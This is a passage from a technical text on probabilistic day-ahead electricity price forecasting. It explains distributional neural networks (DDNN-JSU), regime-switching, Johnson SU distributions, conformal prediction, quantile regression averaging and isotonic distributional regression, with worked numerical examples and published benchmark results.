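Load forecasts greatly improved TabPFN-TS but made little difference to the other three models. This is probably because TabPFN-TS describes each hour mainly by its position in time, such as the hour of the day and the day of the week, and does not use recent prices as separate inputs. Without load forecasts, it has little besides the calendar to indicate that tomorrow will be unusual. The other models work directly with recent prices, which already reflect this week's weather and demand. The 72-point jump therefore measures how much load forecasts help TabPFN-TS, not how much they add to past prices.

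The smaller differences may be due to chance, because the rating covers only 12 one-day forecasting tasks. Load forecasts raised Chronos 2's score from 0.61 to 0.79 on the seventh task and lowered it from 0.67 to 0.45 on the eleventh. Such swings make it hard to learn much from Chronos 2's overall gain of 1.6 points or TOTO's overall loss of 1.2 points.

The second dataset covers American prices for all of 2025 and is much more informative. Here the outside inputs included solar generation and fuel prices as well as load. The next table shows how these inputs changed the average quantile loss, where negative numbers are improvements. Spike hours are the 10% of hours with the lowest or highest prices.

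| Model | All hours | Spike hours | Other hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos 2 | −12.6% | −19.5% | −11.3% |
| TabPFN-TS | −14.2% | −15.2% | −14.0% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | −1.1% | −14.8% | +2.8% |
| TOTO 1.0 | −1.1% | −5.2% | +0.1% |

Chronos 2's loss fell from 1.866 to 1.631. The improvements were statistically significant for Chronos 2 and TabPFN-TS but not for TimesFM.

All four models improved more in spike hours than in other hours. Chronos 2 also improved more in the upper tail than in the middle, with its loss falling by 21% for the 99% quantile and 13% for the median. This is again consistent with a steep supply curve, but TabPFN-TS improved slightly less for the 99% quantile (13%) than for the median (15%). TimesFM improved when prices were extreme and became worse when they were not. This could also happen if the outside inputs merely made its forecasts more variable, so gains in spike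 hours need careful interpretation.

The 2025 results cannot show how much of the improvement came from load, because Pan and Ezzat did not add the inputs one at a time. Solar output and gas prices could account for much of it. Pan and Ezzat also do not make clear whether the load and solar inputs were forecasts or later measurements. If they were measurements, the models used information that no bidder could have had, and the gains would be smaller in practice.

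The four models also use outside inputs differently, and this may matter as much as the inputs themselves. With the same data, two models improved by more than 12% and the other two by about 1%. A disappointing result with load forecasts can therefore mean that the model uses them poorly, not that they contain no new information.

### Revised archives, outages and other bidders

Archived inputs can differ from the ones a bidder saw. Versions of the German renewable series have differed by up to 6,388 MWh. A difference that large in a single hour would exceed the 5 GW of extra load that doubled the price in the invented hour.

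Missing data can cause similar problems. The German load forecasts that Möbius and colleagues downloaded had 1,105 missing hours in four years, about 3%. They filled each gap with the average of the values a week earlier and a week later. This is reasonable for a historical study, but a live forecaster does not have next week's value. The only sure remedy is to save every input at the time of the forecast.

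Even a perfect load forecast describes only demand. If 5 GW of cheap plants are out of service, the rest of the supply curve moves 5 GW to the left. In the invented hour, the price at a load of 45 GW would then be 160 EUR/MWh instead of 80. Möbius and colleagues include outages known before the auction in their cost-minimising model, but the expert regression and LEAR-type model above have no such input, so they can respond to an outage only after it has affected a price.

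Foreign demand can have a similar effect. Möbius and colleagues put Germany's cross-border capacity at 27 GW, more than 30% of its peak load. A cold evening in France can raise German prices even if the German load forecast has not changed. Models could include load forecasts for neighbouring countries, but this would add coefficients and inputs that may arrive late.

The remaining uncertainty is about how other companies bid. Suppose a gas plant has running costs of 85 EUR/MWh and a start-up cost of 40 euros per megawatt of capacity. To break even, it must earn 125 EUR/MWh if it runs for one hour, but only 95 EUR/MWh if it runs for four. Its owner has to guess how long the plant will run before knowing the other bids. Watermeyer and colleagues suggest that such guesses make the highest and lowest prices especially hard to predict. In their tests, the errors were consistently largest in the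 cheapest and most expensive fifths of hours.

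## Models that assume a shape for the price distribution

### Normal errors around a point forecast

A point forecast becomes a predictive distribution once the forecaster assumes a shape for its errors. The simplest assumption is a normal distribution. If m is the point forecast and σ the standard deviation of its errors, the forecast distribution is

F(x) = Φ((x − m)/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the framework of *Forecasting Electricity Prices*, the price distribution is simply the error distribution shifted by the point forecast.

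The normal distribution is symmetric, unlike the distribution of prices. The invented forecast for Wednesday evening had a median of 60 EUR/MWh and a 90% interval from 28 to 110. A normal distribution with the same median and an equally wide interval has a standard deviation of 25, and its interval runs from 19 to 101. Both ends are 9 EUR/MWh too low, and the error is much larger in the upper tail. Under this normal distribution, a price above 200 EUR/MWh has a probability of about one in 90 million, or once in 10,000 years if every hour had this distribution, but German prices exceeded 300 EUR/MWh in 40 hours of 2025.

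A larger σ gives spikes a higher probability but makes the intervals too wide in ordinary hours. Suppose 99 past errors have a standard deviation of 10 EUR/MWh and a spike adds one error of 200. The standard deviation of all 100 errors is about 22, so the 90% interval extends 37 EUR/MWh either side of the forecast and contains practically every price in a calm hour. Weron and Misiorek, in *Point and interval forecasting of wholesale electricity prices*, report a related problem in the Nordic market, where the intervals from all their models were too wide in calm periods.

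GARCH models let the variance change from day to day:

σ²(d) = ω + α × (error on day d − 1)² + β × σ²(d − 1).

In a GARCH(1,1) model with ω = 10, α = 0.3 and β = 0.6, the standard deviation is usually about 10 EUR/MWh. After an error of 40 EUR/MWh, it jumps to 23 and then declines slowly. Misiorek and Weron found in *Interval forecasting of spot electricity prices* that a GARCH component significantly improved interval forecasts. But the model widens the interval only after a large error has occurred, and with normally distributed errors it widens both sides equally.

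In a more recent comparison on German prices for 2023, *Bayesian Neural Networks with Monte Carlo Dropout for Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (Das and Schlüter, 2025) reports a CRPS of 12.97 for a GARCH model with exogenous variables, 9.61 for LEAR and 9.99 for a neural network. Each score is almost exactly half the model's mean absolute error (25.86, 19.24 and 19.94). The average pinball loss equals half the mean absolute error when every quantile is set to the point forecast, so the scores probably measure only the point forecasts.

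### Hidden normal and spike states

Regime-switching models assume that the market is in one of several states at any time, each with its own price distribution. The state can't be observed directly, so it has to be inferred from prices. *An empirical comparison of alternate regime-switching models for electricity spot prices* (Janczura and Weron, 2010) dates the first use of these models for electricity to 1998.

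Take an invented market with two states. On normal days the price has a mean of 60 EUR/MWh and a standard deviation of 15, and on spike days a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 50. The transition probabilities describe how the state changes overnight:

| | Normal tomorrow | Spike tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Normal today | 97% | 3% |
| Spike today | 30% | 70% |

In the long run, 9% of days are spike days, and a run of spike days lasts 3.3 days on average. A forecast for tomorrow takes three steps.

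1. **Infer today's state.** Suppose the model gave today a 10% chance of being a spike day, and the price turned out to be 100. That price is 6.4 times as likely in the spike state as in the normal state. By Bayes' rule, the probability that today is a spike day rises from 10% to 41%.
2. **Move one day ahead.** The probability of a spike day tomorrow is 0.414 × 0.70 + 0.586 × 0.03 = 0.31.
3. **Mix the two distributions.** The forecast is F(x) = 0.69 × F_normal(x) + 0.31 × F_spike(x).

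The mixture has a 95% quantile of 199 EUR/MWh and gives a 15% chance of a price above 150. If today had clearly been normal, the 95% quantile would be 90 and the chance of a price above 150 only 1.5%. The model therefore produces a long upper tail from two symmetric distributions, and it captures how spikes tend to cluster.

To estimate such a model, Janczura and Weron start with guessed parameters and calculate the probability of each regime on each day. They then re-estimate the parameters using those probabilities as weights, and repeat both steps until the likelihood stops rising. *Regime-Aware Conditional Neural Processes with Multi-Criteria Decision Support* (2025), which uses regimes in neural forecasting, calls the transition probabilities a crucial part of the specification because they determine how often each regime occurs and how long it lasts.

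The estimated states do not always match their names. In many early models the "spike" state also included sudden price drops, because it covered anything unusual. In some of them the average price in the spike state was lower than in the normal state. Most of these models used the logarithm of the price, which exaggerates drops. Weron (2008), in *Heavy-tails and regime-switching in electricity prices*, found that regime-switching models work better on the prices themselves.

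Janczura and Weron solved the problem by starting the spike distribution at the median price, so that low prices cannot count as spikes, and by adding a third state for price drops. They fitted the models to daily average prices from Germany and two American markets between 2001 and 2009, split into six datasets. A two-state model with the new spike distribution passed a test of overall fit on four datasets but failed on both German ones. The model passed on all six when it included the third state and a variance that depends on the price level.

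### Why spikes remain hard to time

A model can fit past prices well and still fail to predict when the next spike will begin. In the invented market, a normal day has a 3% chance of being followed by a spike day, whether the next day is windy and mild or cold and still. The model detects a spell of high prices once it has started, but gives almost no warning of the first day.

Charts of past regimes can hide this weakness because they show state probabilities estimated from the whole price series, including later prices. A day that looks uncertain at the time is easier to classify once the next three prices are known, but a forecaster does not have them yet.

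In Janczura and Weron's three-state model for German prices from 2005 to 2009, the spike state applied to 17% of days and had a 90% chance of continuing for another day, which implies an average spell of ten days. The spike state therefore described periods of high prices more than isolated spikes. The model also used daily average prices, which cannot show which hour will be expensive.

An obvious improvement is to let the transition probabilities depend on market conditions. Janczura and Weron describe a 2006 model by Timothy Mount and colleagues that does this with the reserve margin, the spare capacity left after meeting demand. The model predicted spikes well in American prices from 1999 and 2000 if the reserve margin was measured accurately. Many market participants do not have that figure, so Ronald Huisman used temperature instead in 2008. Large deviations from normal temperatures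 raised the probability of a spike, but temperature was less informative than the reserve margin.

Forecasts of residual load and plant outages now provide some of this information before the auction. Hidden states are less necessary in models that use these forecasts, because a regression or neural network can use the same inputs to widen the distribution directly. Misiorek and Weron found that regime-switching models gave better interval forecasts than linear ones, but this does not show that hidden states are necessary, because "regime-switching" also covers threshold models, which change regime when an observed variable crosses a set level.

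### The Johnson SU distribution

A single distribution can be skewed and heavy-tailed without separate states. The Johnson SU distribution has four parameters and the distribution function

F(x) = Φ(γ + δ × asinh((x − ξ)/λ)).

Here ξ sets the location and λ the scale, γ controls the skewness, and δ controls the weight of the tails. A negative γ lengthens the upper tail, and a smaller δ makes both tails heavier. Both λ and δ must be positive. Solving for x gives the quantile formula

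q(τ) = ξ + λ × sinh((z − γ)/δ),

where z is the standard normal quantile for probability τ, such as 1.645 for 95%.

With ξ = 50, λ = 20, γ = −0.5 and δ = 1.2, the 95% quantile is

50 + 20 × sinh((1.645 + 0.5)/1.2) = 50 + 20 × 2.90 = 108 EUR/MWh.

The same calculation gives 28 for the 5% quantile and 59 for the median, which is close to the invented Wednesday forecast. The table compares this distribution with a normal distribution that has the same 5% and 95% quantiles.

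| Quantile | Johnson SU (EUR/MWh) | Normal (EUR/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 | 28 |
| 50% | 59 | 68 |
| 95% | 108 | 108 |
| 99% | 155 | 125 |
| 99.9% | 249 | 143 |

The two distributions have the same 90% interval but imply very different risks beyond it.

The formula is closely related to the asinh transformation that many price models use. If the transformed price is normally distributed, the price itself has a Johnson SU distribution. A linear model of asinh-transformed prices with normal errors therefore assumes this shape, but it usually keeps the standard deviation of those errors fixed. A neural network can change all four parameters of the distribution from hour to hour.

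### How DDNN-JSU produces 24 distributions

DDNN-JSU does exactly that. Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*, started from an ordinary neural network for point forecasts and replaced only its output layer. The inputs are those available at about 11:30 on the day before delivery:

- all 24 prices from one, two, three and seven days before delivery (96 numbers),
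- hourly load forecasts for the delivery day, the day before it and the same day a week earlier (72 numbers),
- hourly forecasts of combined wind and solar output for the delivery day and the day before (48 numbers),
- the latest closing prices of coal, gas, oil and carbon allowances,
- the day of the week.

The network passes these inputs x through two hidden layers:

h₁ = a₁(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = a₂(W₂h₁ + b₂), output = W₃h₂ + b₃.

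The network learns the weights in the matrices W and vectors b. The functions a₁ and a₂ are non-linear, so the network can represent a bent supply curve or an effect of load that differs on windy days. The output has 96 numbers, four parameters for each of the 24 hours. The hours share the hidden layers, but each hour has its own output weights.

Training maximises the likelihood by finding weights that give high probability density to the prices that occurred. The loss for one price y is −log f(y), where f is the density of the forecast distribution. For the Johnson SU example above, the loss is 3.8 if the price equals the median and 10.8 if the price is 250 EUR/MWh. For the normal distribution in the same table, a price of 250 EUR/MWh has a loss of 32. A few spikes therefore strongly push a network with normal outputs towards wider distributions, while the Johnson SU network can fit them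 with a heavier tail.

Before training, the forecaster also has to choose the size of the network, the functions a₁ and a₂, the learning rate and the groups of inputs to include. Marcjasz and colleagues ran an automatic search of 2,048 trials four times. The searches produced very different networks. One had hidden layers of 565 and 962 neurons, with more than 540,000 weights connecting them, and another had layers of 940 and 58. The networks' errors differed by less than 2% on the tuning data but by up to 10% on new data. Because it was impossible to know in advance which network would do best, the final forecast combines all four.

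Two simple ways to combine the networks' forecasts are to average their probabilities, which gives a mixture, or to average their quantiles, which keeps the typical width of the individual forecasts. Suppose two networks forecast normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10 EUR/MWh, one centred on 50 and the other on 70. The mixture has a standard deviation of about 14, while averaging the quantiles gives a normal distribution centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The mixture is wider because it includes the disagreement between the networks as additional uncertainty.

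### The German test of 2019 and 2020

Marcjasz and colleagues tested the model on 554 days of German prices, from late June 2019 to the end of 2020. They retrained each network every day on the previous 1,456 days. The comparison models included the naive benchmark with resampled past errors, LEAR, and an ordinary neural network with the same inputs. They used quantile regression to turn the point forecasts from LEAR and the ordinary network into distributions, using either the individual forecasts or their average.

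The table gives the CRPS on the halved scale and how many of the day's 24 hours had intervals that passed the Kupiec test.

| Model | CRPS | Hours passed, 50% interval | Hours passed, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.585 | 21 | 23 |
| LEAR, quantile regression on the average | 1.662 | 6 | 3 |
| LEAR, quantile regression on individual forecasts | 1.575 | 10 | 8 |
| Point network, quantile regression on individual forecasts | 1.399 | 6 | 10 |
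| Normal network, mixture | 1.351 | 2 | 6 |
| Normal network, averaged quantiles | 1.348 | 13 | 20 |
| DDNN-JSU, mixture | 1.304 | 1 | 4 |
| DDNN-JSU, averaged quantiles | 1.299 | 14 | 13 |

In the best-known comparison, DDNN-JSU scores 1.304 and LEAR scores 1.662, a 22% improvement. Against the better LEAR variant, the best version of DDNN-JSU improves the CRPS by 18%. Nearly two thirds of this gain comes from replacing LEAR with a point network, which lowers the score from 1.575 to 1.399. Producing a normal distribution directly lowers it to 1.348, and changing the shape from normal to Johnson SU accounts for the remaining reduction to 1.299.

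The CRPS averages over all hours and all quantiles, so a much better 99% quantile has little effect on it. The small difference between the two shapes therefore does not show that the normal distribution is adequate for spikes. The normal network also had an advantage over simpler normal-error models because it could change its standard deviation every hour.

DDNN-JSU did less well on coverage. Over 554 days, a 90% interval passes the Kupiec test if its coverage is within about 2.5 percentage points of 90%. DDNN-JSU with averaged quantiles failed in 11 of the 24 hours, and the mixture failed in 20, probably because mixing made the distributions too wide. The normal network with averaged quantiles did better. The naive benchmark passed in almost every hour, although its CRPS was by far the worst.

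DDNN-JSU also had the lowest errors for the median price but not for the mean. Its root mean square error was 6.17 with averaged quantiles, compared with 5.85 for the point network with quantile regression on the individual forecasts. A possible reason is that the mean of a Johnson SU distribution is very sensitive to δ. It is

mean = ξ − λ × exp(1/(2δ²)) × sinh(γ/δ),

and the exponential factor rises from 1.4 to 2.2 when δ falls from 1.2 to 0.8. A small error in the estimated tail can therefore shift the mean considerably while the median hardly moves.

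Later work has greatly reduced DDNN-JSU's lead over LEAR. Hanus and Baruník (2025), in *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, report that newer estimation code lowers the CRPS of LEAR with quantile regression on the average from 1.662 to 1.352 for the same period. DDNN-JSU scored 1.329 in their replication, a lead of less than 2%. They think LEAR scored worse in the original test mainly because of how the software estimated the LASSO.

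Wessel and Allen also re-ran DDNN-JSU on German prices from 2019 and 2020 and obtained a CRPS of 2.65. They reported CRPS on the full scale, so this score does not mean that the forecasts were twice as bad as in the original result.

### Distributions with a more flexible shape

A Johnson SU distribution has only one peak, but in the hypothetical hour with coal plants offering at 70 EUR/MWh and gas plants at 85, uncertainty about the wind would create two, one at each price. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* cites an analysis of supply and demand curves from real German auctions by Florian Ziel and Rick Steinert, who found price distributions with several peaks and extra probability at round numbers.

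Normalizing flows can produce several peaks. They start with a normal variable z and pass it through a series of reversible functions. If g converts a price back into z, the density of the price is

f(x) = φ(g(x)) × g′(x),

where φ is the standard normal density and g′ the slope of g. The Johnson SU distribution is a flow with one simple step, g(x) = γ + δ × asinh((x − ξ)/λ). A full flow uses several steps whose parameters come from a neural network, so it can bend the distribution in more places. That flexibility has not yet paid off clearly for electricity prices, since the flows that Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer trained on German data forecast poorly. But one poor result does not rule out the method.

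Hanus and Baruník use a network to estimate the distribution without assuming a formula for it. For each hour of the day, they take 31 quantiles of past prices as thresholds, and the network estimates the probability that tomorrow's price will be at or below each one. If the thresholds include 40, 60 and 90 EUR/MWh, for example, it might output 15%, 48% and 88%. The probabilities have to rise with the threshold, so the training loss penalizes any decrease. A smooth curve through the 31 points then gives the remaining quantiles.

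The next table compares this network with DDNN-JSU on German prices, again on the halved CRPS scale. Each of the first two rows averages several runs, and the last row averages one run of each network.

| Model | Mid-2019 to 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDNN-JSU | 1.329 | 5.691 | 13.521 | 5.260 |
| Threshold network | 1.374 | 5.551 | 13.475 | 5.240 |
| One run of each, averaged | 1.320 | 4.776 | 13.100 | 5.200 |

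DDNN-JSU was slightly better than the threshold network in the calm first period and slightly worse afterwards, though LEAR with quantile regression beat both from 2021 to 2023. In the first period, DDNN-JSU's advantage was largest in the tails, where its score was 7% lower. Assuming a shape helps there because ordinary prices help estimate the four parameters that determine the extreme quantiles, while the threshold network has to learn the probability of each extreme threshold from very few events.

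Averaging the two networks helped in every period, which suggests that they make different errors. However, Hanus and Baruník describe the individual runs as the best of four. If they chose those runs by test results, a forecaster could not have made the same choice in advance.

Quantile networks output the quantiles directly. With 99 quantiles for each of 24 hours, the output layer has 2,376 numbers instead of 96, and training minimises the average pinball loss. *From Distributional to Quantile Neural Basis Models* (Brusaferri, Ramin and Ballarino, 2025) compared a quantile network with a Johnson SU network on German and Belgian prices from October 2023 to September 2024. It also tested two interpretable networks, NBMLSS and QNBM. The CRPS is on the halved scale.

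| Model | Output | CRPS, Germany | Coverage of 90% interval, Germany | CRPS, Belgium | Coverage of 90% interval, Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson SU network | Parameters | 3.81 | 91.4% | 4.85 | 89.0% |
| Quantile network | Quantiles | 3.86 | 83.1% | 4.86 | 84.4% |
| NBMLSS | Parameters | 3.73 | 91.3% | 4.64 | 87.9% |
| QNBM | Quantiles | 3.79 | 91.1% | 4.65 | 88.9% |

The quantile network had almost the same CRPS as the Johnson SU network, but its intervals were much too narrow. In Germany, its 90% intervals passed the Kupiec test in only 2 hours of the day, compared with 17 for the Johnson SU network. Brusaferri and colleagues suspect overfitting. The results for QNBM support this explanation, because it also outputs quantiles without assuming a shape but is much more constrained, and its coverage was good. The problem therefore seems to be the size and flexibility of the ordinary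 quantile network.

When prices were near zero or negative, the Johnson SU models sometimes produced enormously long tails. Neither quantile model did, which was their one clear advantage. The long tails are consistent with Wessel and Allen's finding that the Johnson SU shape fits negative prices poorly.

The two interpretable networks learn a separate curve for each input and add the curves together. A user can plot, for example, how the load forecast for 19:00 affects the 95% price quantile. Brusaferri and colleagues found that load had a steeper effect in peak hours, and that using interpretable networks did not reduce accuracy in either market. The curves do not prove cause and effect, because inputs such as neighbouring hours' prices are highly correlated and the network can divide a shared effect between them in many ways. Because the curves are separate, the networks also cannot directly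 represent an effect of load that depends on the wind.

### When a new regime changes the tail

A Johnson SU distribution can have heavy or light tails, depending on its parameters. The network learns from past prices how to set those parameters, so a market change can make the predicted tails wrong even if other parameters would fit the new prices perfectly.

Suppose the true δ in the earlier example falls from 1.2 to 1.0 while the other three parameters stay the same. The median rises only from 59 to 60 EUR/MWh, but the probability of a price above 108 doubles from 5% to 10%, and the probability of a price above 249 rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. Over 100 days, a given hour of the day would have about ten prices above 108 instead of five, a difference that could be partly due to chance. Those 100 days would make up 7% of a 1,456-day estimation window.

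Exogenous variables can speed up the adjustment if they explain the change. For example, DDNN-JSU uses the gas price and can learn that expensive gas widens the distribution. But a network trained only on gas prices up to 30 EUR/MWh must extrapolate when gas costs 150 EUR/MWh, and nothing in its training data shows whether δ should change as well.

Other changes do not fit the Johnson SU distribution. As more solar plants switch off at negative prices, probability builds up just below zero, while prices of −500 remain possible. At the same time, expensive gas can lengthen the upper tail. The Johnson SU has one parameter for the weight of both tails and one for skewness, so it cannot combine a cluster near zero, a rare extreme low and a long upper tail without distorting some part of the price distribution.

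Models that drop the fixed family avoid that restriction but still depend on past data. Hanus and Baruník set their thresholds from previous prices, and their network has almost no information about how far prices might rise above the highest threshold. When German prices climbed in June 2022, all their models tended to forecast too low, which they attribute partly to thresholds that lagged behind the market. Regime-switching models have the same problem because they can switch only between states estimated from past data.

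## Turning point forecasts into distributions

Postprocessing builds a price distribution from a point forecast and a record of the errors of earlier forecasts. It needs no access to the forecasting model, so a trader can apply it to forecasts bought from a supplier. An error is the actual price minus the forecast, and each of the 24 hours usually has its own record.

The errors must come from days that were not used to fit the model, because errors on the fitting data are too small. A forecaster therefore needs two periods of past data, one to fit the point model and a later one to collect its errors.

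### Historical simulation

Historical simulation treats tomorrow's error as a random draw from the past errors. If γ(τ) is the quantile of the past errors for probability τ, the price quantile is

q(τ) = point forecast + γ(τ).

Suppose the forecast for an hour is 80 EUR/MWh and the last ten errors, in order of size, were

−20, −9, −6, −3, −1, 2, 4, 8, 15 and 70.

With so few errors, the intervals depend on how the forecaster defines a quantile. Here γ(τ) is the smallest past error such that at least a share τ of the errors are no larger. The 10% and 90% quantiles of the errors are −20 and 15, so the 80% interval runs from 60 to 95 EUR/MWh. The 5% and 95% quantiles are −20 and 70, so the 90% interval runs from 60 to 150 EUR/MWh. Software that interpolates between neighbouring errors can put the upper end of the 90% interval near 125.

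The method also corrects bias. The ten errors average 6 EUR/MWh, so the mean of the forecast distribution is 86 EUR/MWh, while the median is 79. But the spread is the same whatever the forecast. On a sunny Sunday with a forecast of 15 EUR/MWh, the 90% interval would run from −5 to 85, even if the error of 70 EUR/MWh came from a cold evening when supply was tight.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the size of past errors and ignores their sign. O'Connor and colleagues describe the common "split" version, which has four steps:

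1. Fit the point model on one stretch of data.
2. Record the absolute errors of its forecasts on n later days.
3. Sort them and take the one at rank c × (n + 1), rounded up, where c is the desired coverage. Call this value λ.
4. Issue the interval from the forecast minus λ to the forecast plus λ.

The ten absolute errors in the example are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 15, 20 and 70. For 80% coverage, the rank is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, rounded up to 9, so λ is 20. For 90% coverage, the rank is 10 and λ is 70.

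| Interval (EUR/MWh) | Historical simulation | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 to 95 | 60 to 100 |
| 90% | 60 to 150 | 10 to 150 |

The 90% conformal interval extends down to 10 EUR/MWh, although no past price was more than 20 EUR/MWh below its forecast. The only large error came from a price spike, but because the interval is symmetric, the spike widens it equally on both sides. Without the extra 1 in the rank formula, λ would be 20 and the interval would run from 60 to 100 EUR/MWh. The lower end would then be reasonable, but the spike would be far above the upper end.

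This matters most when a forecaster needs quantiles. The usual conversion assumes symmetric errors, with half of the misses on each side, so it uses the ends of the 90% interval as the 5% and 95% quantiles. In the example, this gives a 5% chance of a price below 10 EUR/MWh, though there is no evidence for this in the past errors. An interval can therefore have the right coverage even when both of its ends are poor quantile forecasts.

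### What the conformal guarantee assumes

Conformal prediction is popular because its coverage guarantee holds whatever the shape of the error distribution. The guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the past errors and the new one is equally likely. With ten past errors, the new one has a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest in size. An interval that reaches as far as the largest past error therefore covers the new price with a probability of at least 10/11, or 91%. Reaching only as far as the second-largest would guarantee 82%. The n + 1 in the rank formula is the n past errors plus the new one.

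The guarantee holds on average across all days, so intervals can still be too narrow on days with little wind and too wide on mild, windy ones. The prices that fall outside the intervals can also all be on the same side.

Electricity prices break the exchangeability assumption because the market changes over time. If volatility has recently risen, the newest error is more likely than the others to be the largest. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation suddenly doubles from 10 to 20 EUR/MWh. A forecaster who uses the last 182 days of errors would get roughly the following coverage from a 90% interval:

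| Days since the change | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59% |
| 28 | 66% |
| 91 | 81% |
| 182 | 90% |

Historical simulation adjusts just as slowly. Adaptive conformal methods respond faster by changing the interval width after recent hits and misses.

### Quantile regression averaging

Quantile regression averaging (QRA) lets the spread change with the forecast, and it can use several point forecasts at once. For forecasts p₁ to pₘ, each price quantile is a weighted sum:

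q(τ) = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ) × p₁ + … + βₘ(τ) × pₘ.

For each probability τ, the forecaster chooses the coefficients that minimize the pinball loss over the past days. Forecasting 99 percentiles for each of 24 hours takes 2,376 regressions a day.

Take an invented case with a single point forecast p:

| Quantile | Fitted line | At p = 80 | At p = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 + 0.7p | 60 | 25 |
| 90% | 5 + 1.2p | 101 | 41 |
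| 95% | −3 + 1.4p | 109 | 39 |

The range from the 5% to the 95% quantile is 49 euros wide when the forecast is 80 euros, but only 14 when it is 30. This is plausible because prices are less predictable where the supply curve is steep.

In the last column, the 95% quantile is lower than the 90% quantile, which is impossible. Quantiles can cross like this because each regression is estimated separately. The usual remedy is to sort the values, so that 39 becomes the 90% quantile and 41 the 95% quantile. Sorting never makes the average pinball loss worse. If the price turns out to be 35, the two losses add up to 0.8 before sorting and 0.7 afterwards, and the improvement would be the same for any other price. But if the quantiles crossed because there were too few extreme prices to estimate them, they remain unreliable after sorting.

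Using many point forecasts creates another problem, because forecasts of the same price are highly correlated and the regression can give similar ones large weights of opposite sign. Suppose two forecasts have weights of 1.8 and −0.8. If both are 80, the result is 80. If the first is 90 and the second is 70, their average is still 80, but the result is 106. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023) reports that QRA can have trouble with more than a few inputs and tends to produce intervals that are too narrow.

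The simplest solution is to average the point forecasts and use the average as the only input. This version is called the quantile regression machine (QRM). Other versions shrink the coefficients with the LASSO penalty or require them to be non-negative.

### Early results for QRA

Jakub Nowotarski and Rafał Weron introduced QRA in 2014. *Probabilistic forecasting of electricity spot prices using Factor Quantile Regression Averaging* (Maciejowska, Nowotarski and Weron, 2014) tested it on British half-hourly prices from 2012. The paper compared QRA on five point forecasts with a single regression that had normal errors, and with a factor version of QRA that first condensed 32 point forecasts into one common component.

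| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width (pounds per MWh) | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with normal errors | 83.8% | 16.0 | 27.7 |
| QRA | 85.1% | 15.9 | 25.4 |
| Factor QRA | 86.8% | 16.9 | 25.1 |

The Winkler score is the width of the interval plus, for a 90% interval, 20 times the distance by which the price falls outside it. Both versions of QRA improved the score by 8% to 9%, but all three methods produced intervals that were too narrow. Maciejowska and colleagues think this is probably because prices were more volatile in the test year than in the preceding half-year of training data. Variants of QRA then took the top two places in the price track of the 2014 forecasting competition, and QRA became a standard method in the field.

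Overly narrow intervals have remained a problem. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski, 2023) tested historical simulation, conformal prediction, QRA and QRM on German day-ahead prices from mid-2017 to 2023. None of the four methods passed the Christoffersen test for any of the 24 hours at the 50%, 80% or 98% level. With 2,377 test days, the test can detect even small errors in coverage, but the intervals were too narrow on average at nearly every level examined.

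O'Connor and colleagues cite this study as evidence that conformal intervals are reliable, but the results support that claim only for the German intraday market. Conformal prediction passed there for 19 hours at the 50% level and 20 at the 98% level, but for only 3 at the 80% level. The intraday data also ended in August 2019, before the energy crisis.

The best method in the study widened its intervals when the point forecasts disagreed. It used 673 forecasts from the same regression, fitted on windows from 56 to 728 days long. Before running the quantile regression, it subtracted the average of these forecasts from the price and divided the result by their standard deviation. When it converted the quantiles back to euros, a day with three times as much disagreement got an interval about three times as wide, other things being equal. It passed for 19 of the 24 hours at the 98% level, though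 still for none at 50% or 80%. Disagreement between short and long windows probably helps because it suggests that the market has changed.

### Isotonic distributional regression

Isotonic distributional regression (IDR) assumes only that the probability of the price exceeding any given level does not fall when the point forecast rises. Among the distributions that satisfy this condition, it chooses those with the lowest CRPS on the past data. It does not assume a linear relationship or symmetric errors, and it has no settings to tune.

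To calculate them, the forecaster sorts the n past days by their point forecasts. For each price level z, a day gets the value 1 if its price was at or below z and 0 otherwise. IDR then finds the probabilities Fᵢ(z) closest to these values, by least squares, that satisfy

F₁(z) ≥ F₂(z) ≥ … ≥ Fₙ(z).

Where the values break this order, IDR pools neighbouring days and gives them their average. Four invented days are enough to see how this works:

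| Day | Forecast | Actual price | P(price ≤ 35) | P(price ≤ 65) | P(price ≤ 75) | P(price ≤ 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 60 | 75 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 70 | 65 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| D | 90 | 120 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Day B had a lower forecast than day C but a higher price. At 65 EUR/MWh, the four values are therefore 1, 0, 1 and 0. Because the values must not increase as the forecast rises, IDR replaces the middle two with their average, 0.5. A forecast of 60 or 70 EUR/MWh then gives equal chances of 65 and 75 EUR/MWh.

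A new forecast p between two past forecasts gets a weighted average of their distributions:

F(z) = w × Fᵢ(z) + (1 − w) × Fᵢ₊₁(z), with w = (pᵢ₊₁ − p) / (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ).

A forecast of 80 is halfway between days C and D, so w is ½. The result is a 25% chance of 65 EUR/MWh, a 25% chance of 75 and a 50% chance of 120.

The example also shows two weaknesses of IDR. For a point forecast of 40, it predicts a price of exactly 35 with certainty, because day A is the only evidence. More data reduce this overconfidence, but IDR can still rely on just a few days at either end of the forecast range. It also cannot assign probability to a price that did not occur in the window. If the point forecast is 300 EUR/MWh, the four-day version still predicts 120, whereas historical simulation would shift the whole distribution to around 300.

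### Seven methods on the same forecasts

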